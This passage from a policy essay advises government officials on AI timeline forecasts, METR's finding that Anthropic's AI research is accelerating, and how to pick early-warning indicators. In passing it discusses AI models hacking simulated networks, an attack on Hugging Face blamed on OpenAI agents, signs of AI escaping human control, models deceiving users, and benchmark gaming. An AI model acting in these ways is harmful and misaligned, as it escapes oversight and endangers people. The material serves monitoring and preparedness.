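| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is the harder milestone, so the last revision is bigger than it looks in the table. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029.

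In January 2026, the scenario's date for superhuman coders was still 14 months away, and officials had only seen some forecasters move their predictions later. That was a fair reason to spread preparations over more years, but it cast doubt on the mechanism only if the forecasters had changed their dates because some step in it wasn't happening.

### The February 2026 grading

One step did seem to be lagging. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared actual progress with the scenario's pace for each numerical prediction and found that, overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

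| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category instead, which gave 58–66%. That choice was sensible, but they were grading their own forecast, so an official should have recorded the whole range, from 58% to 84%.

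An error in a published graph made one measure even harder to grade. METR's time horizon is the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. It had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the forecasters' own model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the line they had mistakenly drawn on the graph. The forecasters also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but some of those were hard to get wrong. For example, they predicted frequent updates to models, but one reader pointed out that they had never defined "frequently".

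At 65% of the predicted pace, the forecast slips by only about 11 to 18 months. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

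The step that lagged was how much AI speeds up AI research, which the forecast's mechanism depends on. A randomized trial by METR had found that open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The forecasters lowered their estimate of the speedup for that period, and their new estimate for the end of 2025 was only about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

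On this evidence, an institution should have become slightly less confident in the mechanism and moved the date back by about a year. It had no reason to stop monitoring, especially since the forecasters had named what they would watch next. If 2026 kept pace with their scenario, then by the end of the year AI would be speeding up software research 1.9 times, the leading company would be earning $55 billion a year, and the time horizon would be about three working weeks at an 80% success rate. The forecasters cautioned that even then it would be hard to say with much confidence whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

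### The dates come back

Two months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because METR's time horizon appeared to be doubling faster than the three had thought. They had previously estimated that it doubled every 5.5 months. After new measurements, Kokotajlo estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady trend, that brings the forecast forward by about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. An official should have given this change less weight than the part of the revision based on METR's measurements, which anyone could look up, because nobody could check Kokotajlo's impression of a model.

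Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) separately supported the faster trend. It compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability.

FutureSearch moved its forecast by only a year, from 2032 to 2031. Its forecaster was struck by how closely events had followed the story, and one match is very good. *AI 2027* predicted that training a model to code would also make it a good hacker. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Other matches are looser. FutureSearch likens the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic, which a judge blocked, to a passage in which OpenBrain sidelines individual employees who sympathize with AI safety. It also admits that China, which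 has a major role in the story, had done little. Anybody who searches a detailed story for resemblances to real events will find some, so officials should count only matches to predictions they listed beforehand.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought reality was moving 70–90% as fast as the story (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 and thought it would be 20 with an Automated Coder. He assumed that the uplift minus one doubled every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The full model gave similar dates whether the forecasters used uplift, revenue or the time horizon.

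The forecasters' ranges were more useful to an official than their medians. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a 10% chance by January 2027. All these figures assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could. A ministry that thought a 10% chance by mid-2027 was worth preparing for could have ignored the difference between a median of 2027 and one of 2030.

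### What METR found at Anthropic

A small METR team, equivalent to two or three full-time employees, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from mid-August, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. On 5 November the team reported that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

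Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index of combined benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may have been less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

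METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check its reasons, because Anthropic redacted them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

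So an official has to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models. It had also criticized the company in May, when METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and overlooked the possibility that AI was already speeding up research substantially. Anthropic's own motives were mixed, since fast progress might attract both investors and regulators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was about to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down.

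A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.) Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten.

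### The forecasters' response

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published the update in which they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's.

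They acknowledged this openly and said they had reached no firm conclusion about why the model was wrong. But one of their new dates came from the same model. They kept only the few simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and the median date in those was February 2027. When a model is this badly wrong, the runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons. Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May, made the date later. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and an official should have relied more on those.

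In November an institution had good reason to become more confident in one part of the mechanism, that AI can substantially speed up AI research. It also had to treat 2027 as a serious possibility and check which of its preparations could be ready by then. The report gave it much less reason to change its mind about what would follow. METR studied how fast one company's models were improving. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

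### Two ministries

Two hypothetical ministries opened files on *AI 2027* in April 2025. The first closed its file in January 2026, when the authors' median forecasts had reached 2029 and 2032. The second had one official spend a day a month on the measures the forecasters were watching.

By April, the second ministry would have seen both the faster growth in the time horizon and Epoch AI's finding. In May it could have read METR's complaint about Anthropic's risk report, and in August the new estimate of 70–90%. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. This evidence would not have settled the matter, but in November the ministry would have known what the new figure replaced and whom to ask about it. When the first ministry heard a claim of superhuman AI within 14 months, it would have had only a closed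 file recording that the forecast had slipped. It could easily have dismissed the claim for that reason, or panicked.

The second ministry's advantage had limits, because the best evidence was inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate. The unreleased models made that argument hard to defend. People who followed the subject full time were also surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose model of AI progress Tadepalli uses, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Spending a day a month on the subject would not have made the ministry better at forecasting than these people, but it would have kept the ministry from mistaking a revised date for a failed prediction, and that benefit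 is worth much more than the time it takes.

### The case against taking the dates seriously

Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to late 2029 and then back to 2027 within about 20 months. A sceptic can fairly say that an estimate so easily moved can't have been well supported. Differences between the milestones explain part of the movement, but not most of it. The revisions went in both directions, so he was not simply postponing. Still, if a few months of data can move a median by a year and a half, nobody should base a budget on the latest one.

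The 4% may show either that the model was poor or that METR's estimate is too high. If a ministry had agreed with the model, and thinks METR is five times as likely to report such a speed-up if it is real as if it isn't, its credence in the speed-up should rise from 4% to about 17%. That is a large change but still far from certainty. The right figure is probably higher, since Anthropic's own estimate had already made 4% look too low, but readers who immediately treated the speed-up as a fact skipped this step.

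Tadepalli, who largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer before changing his mind, makes the most detailed objection. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling that computing power relative to trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI. Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that staff report. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its best models, and he suspects that few people there would agree. Google DeepMind, which many had written off, also released models that caught up with its rivals' public ones, which counts against the view that having the best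 internal AI now determines which company leads.

Tadepalli's point about experiments seems strong to the extent that nobody outside Anthropic can check it. It reduces AI's share of the acceleration, but the acceleration remains, and more computing power for experiments brings the next model sooner whatever the cause. His other main argument is more relevant to the danger. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, which many people who forecast later dates accept may come soon. They doubt that an AI that excels at AI research would quickly become better than experts at everything else, because it might lack data from other fields. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, but METR's report doesn't test the step from AI research to other fields.

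Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay, has a similar track record. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee like Kokotajlo, extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms and called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. After two years, his nearer-term claims look good. He expected AI to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and AI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad fits that, although "outpace" is too vague to grade strictly. He also expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Trump's task force is not such a project, but the date hasn't come.

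The central claims of both works are therefore still open. So far, forecasters have graded only the earlier predictions, about benchmark scores, revenue, and the speed of research. Those results justify more trust in the authors' next claim about capabilities than was justified in April 2025, but they can't show whether an intelligence explosion will follow or whether people would lose control of it. Mowshowitz, who thinks many of the people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even with no attempt to slow down. A ministry that agrees should record that view now, along with how much credence it will give the central claims if 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion.

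## Choosing indicators that warn in time

A ministry may have written down what it will believe if 2027 passes without incident, but it still has to decide what to watch before then. An indicator is an observable development, chosen in advance, that should change officials' estimate of how likely a danger is. Officials can learn from a good indicator in any month, even if the forecast behind it is off by years, whereas they learn from a forecast date only when it arrives.

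### What the Cold War lists left to judgement

In the late 1940s, American analysts began listing the signs of a coming attack. They called each sign on the list an "indicator", and evidence that it was actually happening an "indication". According to Grabo, they asked military questions such as whether an adversary was mobilising, moving units forward, building up supplies, requisitioning transport or imposing unusual secrecy.

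North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 largely surprised US intelligence agencies. Within weeks they had an interagency group, soon called the Watch Committee, which met at least weekly and reported to the most senior intelligence officials. It lasted 25 years, and for most of that time it had a full-time staff who studied only indications.

Even with a full list and a full-time staff, the analysts had to decide what the indications meant. The political indications were easy to list but hard to use, because a country needs to take very few political steps before it attacks and can fake most of them. Germany's pact with the Soviet Union came about a week before the Second World War, and almost everyone read it correctly. Japan took care to give no such sign in 1941. The Soviet Union hid its intentions when it sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 but was openly angry with Czechoslovakia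 in 1968, so even one government's past behaviour was a poor guide to its next move.

Analysts also needed to know what their own side was doing, since an adversary that sees your troops move may put its own on alert. Similarly, an AI company that suddenly tightens security around a model may have found something alarming in it or only be complying with a new rule.

Grabo thinks the best warnings usually come from reviewing weeks or months of evidence. This requires people who remember the early signs, whereas a duty officer sees only today's. New indications may even stop appearing just before an attack. An indicator list therefore needs someone who keeps working on it over time, like the official who spent a day a month on *AI 2027*.

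### Five tests

Before an indicator goes on the list, officials should put it through five tests. Each has a failure to illustrate it.

| Test | Question to ask | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| It separates the hypotheses | How much likelier is this sign if the danger is near than if it isn't? | Egypt's exercises by the canal, which happened every year |
| It appears early | Will there still be time to act? | The Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, hours before the attack |
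| Someone can observe it | Who would see it, and would they tell us? | The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report |
| It is hard to game | Who would gain by faking or hiding it? | Meta's entry on a public AI leaderboard |
| Its threshold is fixed beforehand | Exactly what result would count? | The "frequent" model updates in *AI 2027* |

Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in a public benchmark (a standard test for AI models) that was specially tuned for conversation and differed substantially from the version it released. Sarma and colleagues use this and similar episodes to show how unreliable public benchmarks are when companies want high scores. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's score.

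Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, when researchers introduced it in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s, where the test barely distinguished between them. An official who had picked 85% as a threshold in 2020 would have got the signal on time but struggled to interpret it.

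Sarma and colleagues are wary of letting thresholds trigger a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Yet they also recommend triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. The two positions are compatible if crossing a threshold obliges officials to reconsider by a set date without dictating what they conclude. Officials should still set the threshold in advance, because otherwise people who don't want to reconsider will dismiss it as unimportant once AI has crossed it.

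### What a sign is worth

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is near. It picks an indicator that it would expect to see 80% of the time if the danger is near and 20% of the time if it is not. These are the same figures as for the leaking dam, so seeing the indicator should raise the ministry's estimate to 31%.

People tend to neglect what a missing indicator implies. In 100 such cases, the danger is near in 10, and the indicator is missing in 2 of those. It is also missing in 72 of the other 90. If the indicator is missing, officials should therefore lower their credence that the danger is near from 10% to 2 in 74, or about 3%. This only applies if they really looked for it and their monitoring was working.

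Officials can multiply the likelihood ratios of several indicators only if the indicators are independent once we know whether the danger is near. Two such indicators with a ratio of 4 each have a joint ratio of 16 and raise the ministry's credence from 10% to 64%. If the second always accompanies the first, it adds nothing, and the credence stays at the 31% given by the first alone. Most real pairs fall in between. Suppose that, once the first has appeared, the second follows 90% of the time if the danger is near and 70% of the time if it isn't. The second then has a ratio of only about 1.3, and the two together raise the credence to 36%.

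Grabo's term for the extreme case is "false confirmation", in which reports from apparently independent sources share one origin. AI indicators can share an origin even when nobody is repeating anyone else's report. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so an official who treats them as separate warnings is counting one development twice.

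### Canaries

Coal miners used to take canaries underground to warn them of bad air. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a three-step method for finding similar warning signs in AI, in the form of early milestones that open the way to many later ones. Cremer and Whittlestone were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts for dates, because the answers don't show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds.

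1. The organisers choose an event that worries them and ask experts what stands in its way. They ask each expert only about matters within that person's experience. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of everyday methods, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. The organisers turn each limitation into a milestone.
2. The experts draw a map of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow progress on B. They argue about the arrows with a mediator's help and vote if they can't agree.
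3. They pick out the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, along with any bottleneck that blocks the only route to something important. These are the canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone give the example of AI that manipulates voters. They would first ask people who run online political campaigns what holds them back. One plausible answer is that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Better handling of language would remove that obstacle, so the next step would be to ask linguists and AI researchers which language skills have to come first.

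In a second illustration, they look for signs of AI that matches an average adult at economically relevant tasks. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts about what machine learning lacked, and Cremer and her co-author drew the arrows on their map themselves. The map gave three candidate signs: representations that separate a scene or sentence into reusable parts, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things nobody can see directly, such as intentions.

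The candidates are sensible, but they do badly on the last of the five tests. AI models now finish long software projects, yet nobody could say which month they acquired flexible memory. An institution using the method also needs to turn each canary into a result that two people who disagree about AI would score the same way.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge other limits. The map may be wrong and direct attention to the wrong research. Progress after a canary may be too fast for anyone to use the warning. A good map of what stands between today's AI and a dangerous system could also serve as a research plan for building one. They still think a rough map is better than each official's private guess, and they would rather watch a few too many canaries than miss one.

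### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute instead ranked possible indicators by how much knowing their outcomes would change people's minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the person's probability of extinction. Together they looked for events, usually at three successive dates, that the interviewee thought at least 10% likely and that would greatly change that probability. The interviewee gave a new estimate for each event, assuming it had happened. A team that included the interviewers then turned the ideas into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answer, and considered how each rule might give a misleading yes or no. Finally,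 eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much each answer would change their own probability of extinction.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is the expected fall in uncertainty from learning the answer. Let p be today's credence in the danger, q the probability that the answer to the question is yes, and p₁ and p₀ the credences after a yes and a no. Then

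value of information = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H is 1 when the credence is 50% and 0 when it is 0% or 100%.

Unlike ranking by likelihood ratio alone, this measure accounts for how rarely a sign may appear. Both rows of the table start with a credence of 10%.

| | Seen if danger is near | Seen if not | Likelihood ratio | Uncertainty removed, on average |
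|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary sign | 80% | 20% | 4 | 22% |
| A spectacular sign | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.6% |

The spectacular sign would be nearly conclusive, but officials who watched only for that would almost certainly see nothing and learn almost nothing.

In the study, nine of the 13 tree questions selected for comparison were more informative than all ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews, which were the superforecasters' favourites, were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

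| Question | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes, movement, housing or work | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
| Best question from the forecasting websites | 0.28% |

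Even the best question would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty. The sample was tiny, the forecasters spent a minute or less on some of their answers, and most of the experts were already worried about AI.

The larger problem with the top entry is that it would change a sceptic's mind only after a large number of people had died. Value of information measures how much an answer would shift someone's view, not whether there would still be time to act. An institution should first remove every question whose answer would come too late, then rank the rest. It should also put the questions to both camps, because the experts found more to learn from AI's capabilities and from whether anyone had succeeded in aligning it, and those signs could come earlier.

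The fourth question shows what good resolution rules look like. The answer is yes if, by 2050, developers have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable or destroy an AI that has done something such as hacking or infiltrating key systems. The attack on Hugging Face involved hacking, so whether it counts would depend largely on how much OpenAI had to spend to stop its agents, which people who disagree about AI could settle from the company's accounts.

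The interviews took a lot of work, which AI could reduce by writing the questions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each model proposed a smaller question that would be answered within 30 days, and the researchers measured how far the market price moved when the answer came. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. More capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.90, so current models are probably more useful than those tested. For now, a ministry could let a model draft the list but should have people choose from it.

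### The indicators available in late 2026

None of the main AI indicators passes all five tests. The grades below are rough.

| Indicator | Separates hypotheses | Early | Visible from outside | Hard to game | Clear threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizons | Fairly well | Yes | Yes | Fairly | No |
| Research speed-up in companies | Well | Yes | Barely | No | Partly |
| Pretraining loss | Not yet | Yes | If companies publish | Yes, but easy to bypass | No |
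| UK cyber ranges | Well, for hacking | Decreasingly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incidents | Well, if serious | No | Partly | No | Only in some laws |
| Open-source traces | Unknown | Sometimes | Yes | Some are not | No |

METR's time horizons are public and have moved steadily, but Lifland and colleagues think they have huge weaknesses as a guide to when AI will automate coding. Nobody knows what length of task an AI must be able to complete before it can automate coding, or whether any finite length is enough. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards, and small differences in that assumption produce very different dates.

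They prefer coding uplift, which bears directly on whether AI is accelerating AI research. Sarma and colleagues call that acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. Coding uplift is hard to measure, however. METR's randomised trials were the best method available, and a METR progress report (2026) concluded that recent models were speeding developers up, unlike those of early 2025. But developers who expected AI to help became less willing to join a trial in which they might have to work without it, so the measured speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times was probably too low, and METR now has trouble using the method at all.

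The remaining indicator is surveys of staff, who may overstate the benefits of their own product. Lifland and colleagues point out that a biased measure can still reveal a trend. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later. The part above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, which is more than three doublings. If staff exaggerated that part by a factor of two in both surveys, the number of doublings would be the same. It would be too high only if they had begun to exaggerate more, which is possible when staff have just got a model they love. An official should therefore ask for an identically worded survey every quarter and pay more attention to the change than to the level.

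In November, companies began to publish a quite different indicator, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before any later stage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that companies should use it to compare their models and to set common safety standards. He released OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors where the company stands.

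Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. On the measure they used, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. One would expect such a break if AI had begun to do much of the research, but also if a backlog of earlier research had taken effect all at once. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that one of its executives described the model released around the break as the combined result of two years of research. If a break was 80% likely with AI doing much of the research and 60% likely without it, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3.

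Officials can do better by deciding now what to check next. A backlog runs out, so if loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, gw's backlog explanation will look much weaker. Other companies' curves would also help, and Anthropic has published its own.

Loss also misses part of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point for Anthropic. Companies that agreed to limit loss would have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning. Loss may still be a good indicator to watch, provided that nobody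 relies on it alone.

A gap between indicators can be informative. OpenAI's loss broke its trend, but two broad indices of capability did not. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer answers. If it is right, an official who watched only the indices would have missed the break in pretraining.

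The evidence on hacking ability is much clearer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into. On 1 December, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run without human help. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

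These results bear directly on the capability claim in Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet. They don't prove it, because the simulated network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models some extra access, and the institute had turned off the models' safeguards. As indicators, the ranges had a threshold that anyone could understand, but models went from the first success on the weak network to complete success on the hardest in only eight months. The institute now needs a harder range, preferably one with active defenders. It should also report how far each model gets, because a pass-or-fail result gives no warning of a jump like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

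Incidents are the most persuasive indicator but usually the last to appear. A raw count is misleading because a company that deploys ten times as many agents will have more incidents even if each agent is as safe as before. Officials should ask for incidents per million agent-hours, or a similar rate, and count the most serious ones separately.

Outsiders may be able to detect some incidents themselves. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in open-source intelligence, cybersecurity and AI safety and rated 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. They rated two highly on both feasibility and value: user-posted conversations in which a model deceives or manipulates, and output out of proportion to the task, such as a state-level hacking technique used for something trivial. They rated round-the-clock activity low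 in value because it is easy to mimic. Traffic from agents to the few cloud companies that run the largest models would be very revealing but is harder to observe.

These ratings were published in June 2026 without a confirmed loss of control to test them against. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later, and investigators could now check which of the 12 traces it left and how early each appeared. Until someone does, a ministry should use the ratings only as suggestions about where to look.

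### Why access matters

Bollinger and colleagues concede that outsiders cannot see many of the most diagnostic traces, including companies' records of what their models do and evidence of research speed-up. An institution without access can follow the weaker indicators closely and still miss the strongest ones.

Two arrangements in the autumn of 2026 gave outside evaluators a little more access to AI companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes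 independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Comparing these assessors to bank examiners gives them too much credit. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can compel answers, while these assessors are there because the companies agreed to have them. METR's first report on Anthropic showed officials how much a redacted account can leave out. They could ask that one cleared person in government read the full version.

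A company's power to delay reports also makes silence hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether a quiet month means that assessors found nothing or that the company is still reading their draft. A fixed publication date would solve this, because a missing report would then be informative. Since METR works inside both companies, two reports may share the same methods, so officials should give them less weight than two independent reports.

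### Will there be a fire alarm?

Some people doubt that any indicator will make a difference. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky starts from an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. 75% of students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

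Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable for people who may already have seen the smoke. He thinks nothing will do the same for AI, so people will see that their colleagues are calm and fail to act, possibly until it is too late. He once asked a conference panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. By his account, only a couple of them answered, and tentatively, although the panel had sounded sure that human-level AI was decades away.

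The psychology is sound, and the record supports him, since AI systems have beaten benchmarks without changing policy. But he may be too pessimistic about institutions, which can build an alarm. If a ministry, its advisers and the main companies agree in advance that a certain result obliges them to meet, nobody has to be the first to act. Katja Grace's 2021 reply to him, *Beyond fire alarms*, argues that people do act together on dangers even without an alarm. Individuals respond too, as Dwarkesh Patel did when AI began to solve famous problems in mathematics.

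His question to the panel is also a good way to set thresholds. An official can ask it of every expert who gives reassurance, write down the answers and check them two years later. An expert whose answers hold up has earned some trust, while one who can't answer should admit to being less certain.

### Waiting for a warning shot

Many people who accept that AI could be dangerous expect a warning shot, an event that does limited harm and frightens governments into acting. If one were sure to come, governments could reasonably wait for it and avoid spending money and political capital on a danger that might not exist.

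However, many things have to go right. The event has to come while there is still time to act. People have to notice it, be surprised by it and see that AI caused it. They then have to demand restraint, though they might equally well demand more AI for defence. Finally, somebody needs to have a workable policy ready. If there are eight such conditions, each independent and 80% likely, all eight hold only 17% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because an event bad enough to meet one condition will tend to meet others, but it is well short of certainty.

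Covid-19 killed many millions of people, yet most governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage, but Americans queued for petrol and the White House stepped in. Disruption to daily life seems to attract more public and political attention than technical seriousness does.

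The attack on Hugging Face should have been a nearly ideal warning shot, because it was sudden and OpenAI itself said that its models were responsible. Yet two months later the US president was still calling the danger a hoax, and California's reporting law did not cover the attack. The attack did have some effect, since people cited it in later debates. Those who hope for a bigger shock can fairly say that this one hurt hardly anybody, but a bigger one would do more damage and might leave a government too busy with the emergency to deal with its cause.

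An official who puts a warning shot on the indicator list should record its two effects on the risk estimate separately. The event would raise the estimate because it is evidence that the danger is real, but it might also lower the estimate by prompting safeguards. If no safeguards follow within a few months, only the increase remains.

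## Matching the response to the odds

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil may never agree on how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, but a minister can act without settling the question. Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on its cost and the harm it would prevent, as well as on the odds, so people who disagree about the odds can still support it.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a danger has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a share e of the loss if it is. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L. The precaution is worth taking when the second figure is smaller, which means when

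p > C/(eL)

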